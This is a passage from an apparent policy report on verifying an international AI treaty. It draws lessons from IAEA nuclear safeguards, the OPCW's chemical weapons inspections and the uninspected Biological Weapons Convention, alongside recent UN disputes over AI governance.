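Fragmentation allows forum shopping, in which states take an issue to whichever institution will give them the result they want. Rich countries did this in the 1980s when they moved intellectual property from a specialised UN agency into trade negotiations, where they had more leverage. For AI, a developer's government might choose the testing body with the easiest tests. But Cihon, Maas and Kemp point out that forum shopping can also help, for instance by letting states bypass a deadlocked institution,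 and that separate bodies sometimes learn to coordinate without anyone in charge.

They concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could do better than a fragmented system, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than having none. They advised watching whether the fragmented system organised itself. That advice is six years old and concerned AI governance as a whole, which includes privacy, trade and labour as well as catastrophic risk. Verification is a narrower job, and some parts of it work badly when split between organisations. If one organisation counts chips and another reviews training records, neither can tell whether the recorded work accounts for all the chips unless they share their data. Model evaluation is easier to split, because several laboratories can test the same model and compare their results.

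This suggests using a single verifier for compute, whether new or inside an existing agency, and several qualified bodies for evaluation. The verifier and the evaluators would still need a secure connection so that the evaluators could confirm that the model in use is the one they tested.

### What governments say they will accept

The United States has opposed even a UN panel that studies AI and has no power to inspect anyone. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 for the 40-member scientific panel, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a major overreach of the UN's mandate and said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

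American and Chinese delegates repeated this disagreement at the Security Council in September. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the American representative opposed global governance of AI and transferring responsibility to international organisations. China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. Ambassador Fu Cong accused "some major powers" of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony. President Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and intended to stay there.

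China supports cooperation, but it might not accept inspections. Calling for restrictions carries little risk while the United States blocks them, and it may appeal to a country that is behind in AI development. The United States objects to any international authority over American AI, so it would oppose a new agency as much as an existing one, unless it helped design the new agency and had a large say in running it. The two governments have at least begun talks on AI.

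The divisions widened in November, when the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, voted on a Russian draft resolution. The draft supports the scientific panel and the UN's dialogue on AI governance and affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing a UN press release, reports 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions. *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (72news.ru, 2026) gives the same counts for and against but 42 abstentions, as does CNews. China, India and Brazil voted in favour.

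The vote is a poor measure of support for a new institution, because many opponents objected to the procedure or to Russia's text. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before proper talks had begun. Norway voted against the draft two months after launching the Call for Control. Some other states had practical worries. Mexico voted yes but wanted states to respect the mandates they had already given the panel and the dialogue, and Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part.

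Still, America's allies in Europe and Asia supported the scientific panel in February, and nine months later many of them opposed a resolution meant to support its work. That is discouraging for those hoping to build a verifier through the General Assembly. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December, but even if it passes, it will not require any state to admit inspectors.

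## How the International Atomic Energy Agency came to verify a treaty it was not created for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its founders mainly wanted to spread civilian nuclear power. President Eisenhower had proposed it in 1953 as a kind of bank. The nuclear powers would deposit uranium, other countries would use it in reactors, and the agency would check that nobody made bombs with it. Countries made little use of the bank because they found it easier to buy reactors and fuel directly from the United States and other suppliers. But the agency kept its power to inspect, and when the NPT took effect in 1970, it took on the much larger job of verifying the treaty. The IAEA is therefore both the usual model for a new AI verification body and the best-known case of a treaty using an existing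 one.

### The handover

The agency's statute lets it apply safeguards, meaning accounting, monitoring and inspections, to material it has supplied. It can also apply them "at the request of the parties, to any bilateral or multilateral arrangement". Countries that supplied nuclear technology were the first to use this clause. When the United States sold a reactor abroad, it and the buyer could ask the agency to take over the checks. By the late 1960s the agency had written inspection rules for reactors and fuel plants and had applied them for several years.

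The treaty's negotiators relied on the same clause, so nobody had to amend the agency's statute. Article III of the NPT obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards and leaves the details to a separate agreement between each state and the agency.

The agency needed a new text for that agreement because its existing rules covered particular reactors and shipments, while the treaty covered all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. In 1970 the agency's Board of Governors set up a committee open to all members, which produced a standard text in less than a year. Finland's agreement, the first, took effect in February 1972, about two years after the treaty did. Others took much longer. The agreement with Euratom, the European Community's own nuclear inspectorate, and its member states without nuclear weapons did not take effect until 1977.

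The inspection system was set up quickly, but its powers were limited. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets or burden their companies, while companies in the nuclear powers would not face the same checks. The standard agreement therefore confined routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. It also allowed special inspections elsewhere, but the agency rarely tried to use them. These limits reflected what governments would accept, so a new agency founded in 1970 would probably have had them too.

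### From the material account to the yearly conclusion

The standard agreement defines the inspectors' task as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The target time for detection depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The agency uses these figures. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

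| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Some physicists argue that a skilled designer would need much less, but the figures at least give inspectors a definite target.

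Safeguards begin with the operator's accounts. Each facility records what it receives and ships, and periodically measures everything it holds. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the resulting inventory lists each material's type, quantity, form and exact location. The agency then calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

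Suppose a store starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should then hold 550 kg. If the operator measures 546 kg, either 4 kg are missing or the measurements are slightly wrong.

Measurement error matters little at an ordinary reactor, where inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies, but a great deal at a plant that handles liquids and powders. If such a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency cannot rely on the annual balance alone there, so it also takes frequent measurements and uses permanent instruments.

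Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. After measuring the contents of a container, an inspector can seal it and later check the seal instead of measuring again. Cameras record movements around storage areas and reactor pools. On their visits, inspectors count and weigh items, measure radiation, send samples to laboratories and compare the records with what they find. If a seal is broken or the video has a gap, the agency may have to measure everything again, although neither proves cheating.

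About once a year, the agency draws a conclusion about each country. Krawec describes how analysts combine the country's declarations, the agency's own inspection results, and other information such as trade data, news reports and tips from other governments. Analysts can check each source against the others. For example, import records might show that a company bought equipment no declared facility needs, even if all the declared nuclear material is accounted for.

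### Iraq, North Korea and the protocol that followed

Iraq showed that accounting for declared material reveals little about undeclared material. It had joined the NPT and accepted regular inspections at its Tuwaitha research centre, where the declared material was in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to admit inspectors almost anywhere. With help from a defector and American intelligence, they uncovered a large secret enrichment programme, including work in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The agency had been checking that declarations were correct, but had mostly not checked that they were complete. The discovery is weak evidence of what routine safeguards can find, because it took a war and inspection powers that no state would accept voluntarily.

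The inspectors did better in North Korea. The country joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until 1992. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Within months, the agency's laboratories found that samples from the site pointed to several rounds of separation rather than one. American satellite images also showed two apparent waste stores that North Korea had not declared. In February 1993, the agency demanded a special inspection of them.

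North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The board reported the country to the Security Council, which asked it to comply but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 until 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Rost treats the option to leave with only 90 days' notice as a central weakness in the regime's ability to correct violations. The agency's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return to North Korea among its tasks.

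The two cases persuaded the agency's members to strengthen safeguards. In 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq, the board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to the standard agreement. A state that adopts it reports on uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice but sometimes with only two hours', and can wipe surfaces to check for tiny particles of nuclear material.

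### Participation, cost and the limits of assurance

On 30 June 2025, the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, 144 of which also had Additional Protocols. Participation is close to universal, but the exceptions include four states with nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea says it has left.

The agency's conclusions for 2024 show how much the protocol matters. The IAEA reported that 182 states had comprehensive agreements, which cover all their nuclear material, and that 137 of them also had protocols. Even after decades of practice, it could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 states, about two-fifths of those with comprehensive agreements. For 61 more states with protocols, its conclusion covered only declared material. Most states outside the 75 have little or no nuclear industry, so the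 fuller conclusion is missing for a smaller share of the world's nuclear material than of countries.

The agency's verification work is cheap for what it covers. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). In the early 2020s it spent around €150 million a year from its regular budget on verification and employed between 250 and 300 inspectors. That comes to about €50,000 per inspection, including laboratories, instruments and analysis. At the chip price of $30,000 used earlier, the yearly sum would buy roughly 5,000 AI chips. The cost of inspectors is therefore unlikely to stop states from verifying an AI agreement, although replacing or modifying the chips could cost far more.

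### Iran

Iran's case shows what happens when inspectors find a problem and the state will not resolve it. Iran's safeguards agreement dates from 1974. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) credits Iranian whistleblowers with exposing the country's secret nuclear programme, which an exiled opposition group made public in 2002. Inspectors confirmed violations, and in 2006 the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council. Sanctions and then negotiations followed, and in a 2015 deal Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021.

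A second dispute had already begun in 2019, when the agency started asking Iran about possible undeclared material (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. The board did not find Iran in non-compliance until 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. The agency stopped its verification work in Iran when the attacks began.

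By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had missed, but a new war began on 28 February 2026. An interim deal in June raised hopes of more inspections, and ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) described inspections of the enrichment sites as a key part of it. But *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the board's November meeting, and they have still not entered the bombed facilities.

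The agency lacks information about the most sensitive material. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives the agency's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the attacks, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. At 60%, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities at the 25 kg each given in the table above. The agency aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month, but by December 2026 it had been unable to check the stock for almost 18 months.

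On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there the next day. The attacks prevented the visit, and Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. The agency can see more of what happens above ground. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that it had seen no repair or rebuilding at the damaged sites since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). This evidence is useful but limited, because uranium can be kept in storage containers without any new construction.

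In its November report, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency said it could not conclude "that there has been no diversion". It did not claim that Iran had diverted the uranium. The difference may matter little to a treaty partner, because a government deciding whether to build its own weapon has to plan for the possibility that the material has been diverted.

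Iran presents its refusal as a wartime precaution. In November a deputy foreign minister said inspectors would have to wait until the war had definitively ended, and suggested they probably wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked. On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation added that the IAEA must first condemn the strikes, according to JNS's *Iran*. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, from early December, describes the dispute as unresolved and says Iran also accuses Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel.

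A state that wants to keep inspectors out has an interest in making such accusations, but the fear behind them is reasonable. Anyone who receives declarations and inspection reports learns where the important sites are. An AI agreement would have the same problem because its register of data centres would also serve as a list of targets, particularly if the agreement followed MIRI's draft in permitting attacks on AI hardware as a last resort.

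The board has been slow to act on its own finding. Under the statute, it "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council, yet ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, counts three occasions on which it put this off. It did not vote to report Iran until 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely because both countries can veto it. Earlier UN sanctions had already returned in 2025, when talks on restoring the nuclear deal failed.

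In Iran, the agency's detection worked better than the enforcement that followed. Its inspectors found the uranium traces, investigated them for years and reported honestly what they could no longer verify. But outsiders supplied the first decisive information about the main programmes in Iraq, Iran and Libya, whose secret programme came to light in 2003. The response each time has depended on what powerful governments wanted. Iraq lost its programme after losing a war, North Korea acquired the bomb, and Iran received sanctions, a deal and then air strikes. Wasil similarly concludes from Iran that the agency can inspect and report, but that enforcement depends on the preferences of individual states, especially the great powers.

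### Which parts carry over to AI

Krawec examined 24 of the agency's verification tools and looked for an AI equivalent of each, without arguing for or against an "IAEA for AI". She rates a database of public information as the easiest to copy. The agency's database automatically collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the results. Researchers could build one for AI, covering model releases, patents and chip shipments, without any government's permission. She ranks voluntary reports by AI companies next. Inventories of the hardware in each data centre rank last of the three tools she discusses at length, because no central body can demand them.

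She ranks the tools by how easily people could start using them, not by how well they would detect cheating. A public database would mostly contain what companies choose to publish, and voluntary reports would come most readily from companies with the least to hide. The inventory would be the most useful of the three to a verifier, but it is the only one that needs a treaty. Krawec's more important point is that the agency compares separate sources about the same country. An AI verifier could do the same, for instance by checking a data centre's declared chips against the manufacturer's sales records.

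*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reports common objections to an IAEA for AI: software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions do, private companies play a much larger part, and governments do not agree about the danger. Rost makes the technical objection that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the thing they inspect, while evaluators of an AI model lack that advantage.

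The usual reply is to count chips. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Baker, which argued that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms control if states focused on hardware and prepared the methods in advance. An AI treaty could also borrow the agency's two targets. The significant quantity would be the amount of computation in a forbidden training run, and the detection goal would be the time needed to complete the run. The run described earlier, with 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, would take 29 days, which is close to the month the agency allows for separated plutonium.

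This reply answers only part of the objection. Inspectors can count chips one by one, as they do fuel assemblies, but computing time is more like the plutonium in a large processing plant, where the accounts are only as accurate as the measurements. Diverted plutonium is at least missing from the store, whereas a chip used for a forbidden run is still in its rack, so the next inventory will show nothing wrong. A verifier could seal chips in storage, but it could not seal a working data centre without stopping the work. There it would need the workload checks that Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe, which are much less mature than seals and cameras.

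Other nuclear methods have no good equivalent for AI. Uranium particles can remain on a wall for years, allowing inspectors to reconstruct past activity. A training run leaves no comparable residue in the building once the operator has deleted the records and moved the model. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. They add that releasing a model's trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Anyone can copy the weights, so an inspector who finds one copy cannot know how many others exist. The significant quantity of plutonium has stayed the same for decades, whereas an AI threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved.

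The agency has also mostly inspected states without nuclear weapons. The NPT does not require the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France to accept safeguards, though all five have voluntary agreements under which they choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. The agency's history is therefore weak evidence that the United States or China would admit AI inspectors to its most valuable facilities, but better evidence about the many countries that might later build large data centres with imported chips.

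### Could the agency check AI itself?

Read literally, the statute's request clause might seem to let the agency verify an AI treaty, because the treaty would be a "multilateral arrangement". But the rest of the statute is about atomic energy, so a state that wanted to block inspections of its data centres could plausibly argue that the clause doesn't cover AI. Amending the statute would face the delays already described.

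Even a new nuclear task needs the board's approval. When reporters asked Grossi in June 2026 about checking a possible deal between the United States and Iran, he said he would have to go to his board "to ask them for permission" (Yonhap, *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal*, 2026). The board gave similar permission in 2015, when it authorised inspectors to monitor Iran's commitments under the nuclear deal, some of which went beyond the country's safeguards agreement. Members paid much of the early cost through voluntary contributions. The agency could start quickly because it already had the right specialists and was already inspecting Iran, but it would have neither advantage with AI.

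The IAEA could offer experience in running an inspectorate. Its staff know how to design seals, calculate measurement errors, protect confidential declarations and keep working in a country whose government dislikes them. The agency could hire AI specialists, but they would work under a board that is already divided over Iran and would also have to handle disputes about American and Chinese AI. A government angry about an AI finding might retaliate by restricting nuclear inspections. That is a strong reason to lend the agency's methods and some of its staff to a separate AI verifier instead of making the agency responsible for AI verification.

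The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a draft AI treaty that would create a separate International Superintelligence Agency. A footnote to *Article III* explains that the NPT could use an agency that had existed for more than a decade, while no such body exists for AI. The IAEA's early history suggests that governments could instead found a small AI inspectorate now, let it practise on data centres whose owners agree, and name it in a binding treaty later. An AI inspectorate might have far less time to learn than the IAEA, which had thirteen years between its founding and the NPT taking effect.

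## Chemical and biological weapons, with and without an inspectorate

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a dedicated body to verify compliance, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, while the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues studied five security agreements for lessons about AI. They conclude that strong inspection powers have been vital to the OPCW and that the lack of them has undermined the biological treaty.

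The two treaties are the closest comparison, but they differ in more than whether they have inspectors. Governments agreed on the biological treaty during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, and on the chemical one just after it ended. Armies stored thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, which inspectors could count. A biological weapons maker can start with a tiny sample and grow more in the same equipment that produces vaccines. Chemical companies also largely accepted inspection, while drug companies resisted it. The OPCW's better record is therefore partly due to its easier task. AI shares features with both cases, since inspectors can count chips but anyone with a model's weights can copy them.

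### Setting up the OPCW

Negotiators in Geneva worked on the chemical weapons treaty through the 1980s and finished the text in 1992. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997, after 65 states had ratified it. Between those dates, a preparatory commission wrote procedures, bought equipment and trained inspectors, who started work within weeks of the treaty taking effect.

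The OPCW's first inspection came almost four and a half years after states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. The IAEA already existed when states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, yet its first safeguards agreement under that treaty took effect more than three and a half years later. Founding a new organisation therefore seems to have added less delay than one might expect, because much of the wait in both cases was for governments to ratify and negotiate. Some governments continued to delay the OPCW's work after 1997. Inspections of American chemical companies, for example, began only in 2000 because Congress was late in passing the necessary law.

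The OPCW has around 500 staff and spends roughly €80 million a year. It has 193 members, and OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) lists Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan as the only states outside the treaty. Members may not trade the more dangerous chemicals on the treaty's lists with non-members, which gives countries a commercial reason to join. Belfield's proposed ban on chip exports to uncertified countries would work similarly.

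A council of 41 states, none with a veto, supervises the OPCW. Wasil and colleagues explain that each region has a fixed number of seats, some of them for the countries with the most advanced chemical industries, and that most decisions need a two-thirds majority. They also suggest that an AI verifier may need a more inspiring purpose than policing to recruit good researchers. The OPCW combines inspections with training and scientific research, although it does not have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

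### Destroying stocks and inspecting factories

The OPCW's biggest success is the destruction of declared weapons. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors verified the destruction of all of it, ending with the last American stocks in July 2023. Fourteen states also declared 97 production plants. They destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23 to peaceful use.

The treaty's final deadline for this work was 2012, and the two largest owners missed it. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW at the time, recalled in a speech that the treaty offered no legal basis for an extension and that the debates were sometimes fierce (Uzumcu 2024). Members eventually let the main owners continue, with some additional transparency. This was lenient but sensible, because both countries were destroying their weapons in front of inspectors.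 It is also hard to imagine what penalty the other members could have imposed on them.

A state that has destroyed all its declared weapons may still have undeclared ones. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stock, someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed which chemical it was. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and has never declared a Novichok programme.

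Inspectors also visit civilian plants to check that companies are not making weapons. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin that have few peaceful uses. Schedule 3 includes chemicals such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now an ingredient in plastics. Companies report what they make to their government, which declares it to the OPCW. For routine inspections, inspectors give 48 hours' notice at a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals and five days' notice at one that handles only Schedule 3.

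By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, an average of about 170 a year. About 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so a typical plant can go decades between visits. The inspections may still deter a company that fears a random visit, but they provide little assurance about any one plant in a given year. An AI verifier could visit each site more often if its treaty covered only the largest data centres.

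### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover declared plants. For everything else, the treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. The council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

The OPCW must announce an inspection team at least 12 hours before it arrives in the country, and the host then has up to 108 hours to let the inspectors into the site. That makes five days in total, though well before then the host must start recording which vehicles leave the site. Five days is short compared with the month that a very large AI training run might take, but it is long enough to delete the records of a finished run.

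According to OPCW, no state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025. States have had suspicions. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. There are several likely reasons for such restraint:

- The accuser might have to reveal how its spies obtained the information.
- If inspectors found nothing, the accused state could claim that they had cleared it.
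- The accused state could demand an inspection in return.

The longer states go without requesting a challenge inspection, the more hostile the first request will look. In a paper for the Arms Control Association, Masterson (2021) urged members to establish a precedent. Wasil and colleagues count challenge inspections among the powers that made these treaties effective, but no one has used this power, so it is hard to credit the OPCW with its effects. The right to request an inspection might deter some cheating, but nobody can tell how much.

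The United States has also made exceptions for itself that the treaty does not allow. Its 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. If Congress made similar exceptions to an AI agreement, the laboratories that other states most want to inspect could be the easiest to close to inspectors.

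An AI agreement could avoid part of this problem by letting the verifier start short-notice inspections itself. The accusation would then come from technical staff instead of a rival, so a visit would look less hostile. Routine random visits at short notice would also help, because they would not imply an accusation.

### Syria's declaration

Syria is the hardest case the OPCW has faced. In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, and killed more than a thousand people. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the treaty within weeks. The OPCW and the UN then set up a joint mission, which removed more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during a civil war. In January 2016 the OPCW verified that everything Syria had declared was gone.

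Inspectors soon doubted that Syria's declaration was complete. In April 2014 the OPCW formed a team to check it. The team held 27 rounds of talks with the government, took samples, read documents and interviewed people who had worked on the programme. As a result, Syria amended its declaration 20 times, each time admitting to something it had left out. The team also reported 26 issues, and had resolved only seven of them when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

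The new government let inspectors see much more. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that more than 100 locations may have been involved, in addition to the 26 Syria had declared. By May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 of them and had just found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. But when they reached a site near Aleppo in January, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared, and the Syrian authorities said the cylinders had been destroyed at a local scrapyard, according to a Security Council briefing in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

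Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* reports that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014. Syria's UN ambassador complained that Israeli attacks had at times halted the work. In November the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told its annual conference that a team had found more equipment probably connected with chemical weapons. A Syrian minister said his government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition.

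The inspectors deserve credit for refusing to certify Syria's declaration for more than a decade. A body that only collected declarations would probably have recorded Syria as disarmed in 2016. But the inspectors could not find the hidden weapons while Assad's government obstructed them, so they knew the declaration was false long before they knew what was missing.

### Naming the attacker

Chemical attacks continued after Syria joined the treaty. The OPCW's fact-finding mission examined 76 allegations and found 20 cases of likely or confirmed use, 14 of them involving chlorine. Its job was to establish whether an attack had taken place, not who was responsible.

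In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint OPCW–UN investigation to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Investigators blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. In October and November 2017, Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed proposals to extend the investigation, and it ended.

The OPCW, where Russia had no veto, then took over the task. In June 2018 a large majority of its members authorised its staff to identify attackers in Syria. In April 2020 the new team reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Lataminah in March 2017. It was the first time the staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Later reports blamed the air force for chlorine attacks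 in 2018 at Saraqib and at Douma, where investigators identified by name 43 people killed in the attack.

When the Security Council stopped the investigations, a separate organisation with majority voting could restart them. This is good evidence for giving a verifier's members the final say over what it investigates.

The punishment was much weaker than the investigation. In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and related facilities and to resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did neither. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and some other privileges, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The suspension marked disapproval, but it came four years after the attacks at Lataminah and three years after the one at Douma, the latest that the investigators attributed to Syria.

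Syria recovered its rights before meeting the original conditions. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had not completed any of the required measures. But the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), a decision from the previous November, had already allowed the council to reconsider the matter and take partial progress into account. The council restored the rights on 9 July 2026, by consensus according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*. The Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) describes the restoration as a reward for cooperation. That seems fair to a government that inherited the weapons from its enemies, and it gives other new governments a reason to open their files. But a future violator may expect members to relax their conditions.

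### A secret programme under a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and had 187 members in 2024, nearly as many as the chemical treaty. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Russia made the first formal complaint to the Council in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that received American support. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposal to investigate. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, so their vetoes would have blocked it even with more support.

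The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret biological weapons programme. According to Wasil and colleagues, Biopreparat, the organisation at the centre of the programme, employed more than 50,000 people. It produced huge quantities of anthrax and smallpox, some for intercontinental missiles. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and the treaty gave other members no right to inspect the site. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after two of its senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

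Inspectors might not have prevented this. In 1972 the Soviet Union would probably not have signed a treaty that required inspections. Finding the programme would also have been difficult. When American and British experts visited four Soviet sites in 1991, their hosts lied about the work there, and the visitors knew what to look for largely because Pasechnik had told them.

Iraq is better evidence that inspectors can detect biological weapons. In the 1990s the UN commission in Iraq compared the country's imports of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, with what its hospitals could have used, and could not account for many tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. The method resembles the IAEA's material accounts and the proposed accounts for computing time. But here too the inspectors had powers that Iraq accepted only after losing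 a war.

### The protocol of 2001

In 1991, members of the biological treaty asked a group of experts to study possible verification methods. A second group began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995. Its 2001 draft would have created an organisation similar to the OPCW. States would have declared their biological defence programmes and certain laboratories and production sites. Inspectors would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

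In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Ambassador Donald Mahley said it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". American officials also worried that inspections would expose the trade secrets of drug and biotechnology companies and weaken the country's defences against biological attack. Some of that defence work was secret, and that September the *New York Times* revealed projects that included building a model of a Soviet germ bomb.

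These objections were hard to meet together. To catch more cheats, inspectors would have needed to enter more places and see more, which would have exposed more secrets. The American position was still coherent, because a system can be both too intrusive for honest companies and too weak to find a hidden laboratory. But it left negotiators with little to offer, and the talks, which required consensus, collapsed.

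In December 2022, governments set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. Its remit included compliance and verification, according to EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. The group also had to decide by consensus, and its December 2024 session ended without agreement even on smaller steps such as a body to advise members on new science. In late 2026, 25 years after the protocol failed, the treaty still had no inspectorate.

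### Reports that nobody checks

The treaty relies on self-reporting instead. Since 1987 members have exchanged annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-security laboratories, defence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. Members agreed at review conferences that everyone should submit these reports, but many don't.

Participation has risen slowly. Only about 20 states reported in the first years, compared with around 70 by 2010 and roughly half of the members in the early 2020s. Many states let only other governments read their reports.

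The unit that collects the reports circulates them and reminds states of the deadline, but it has no mandate to judge whether they are accurate. It also has too few staff to do much more. Members created it in 2006 with three full-time staff and agreed in 2022 to add a fourth, while the OPCW has about 500. The reports can still help a government that has other information to compare them with, and a sudden change in a state's reports may be a reason to ask questions.

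A country's report proves little by itself. The Soviet Union took part in the early exchanges of reports while Biopreparat was running an offensive biological weapons programme. Russia acknowledged the programme in its report for 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and defectors had revealed it.

### Two tools the UN already has

The UN can investigate a suspected chemical or biological attack even without the OPCW. Under a 1987 procedure, any member state can ask the Secretary-General to send a team. He does not need the Security Council's approval, so no government can veto the investigation. The UN keeps lists of experts and laboratories that governments have offered to lend, so it does not have to pay for a standing inspectorate.

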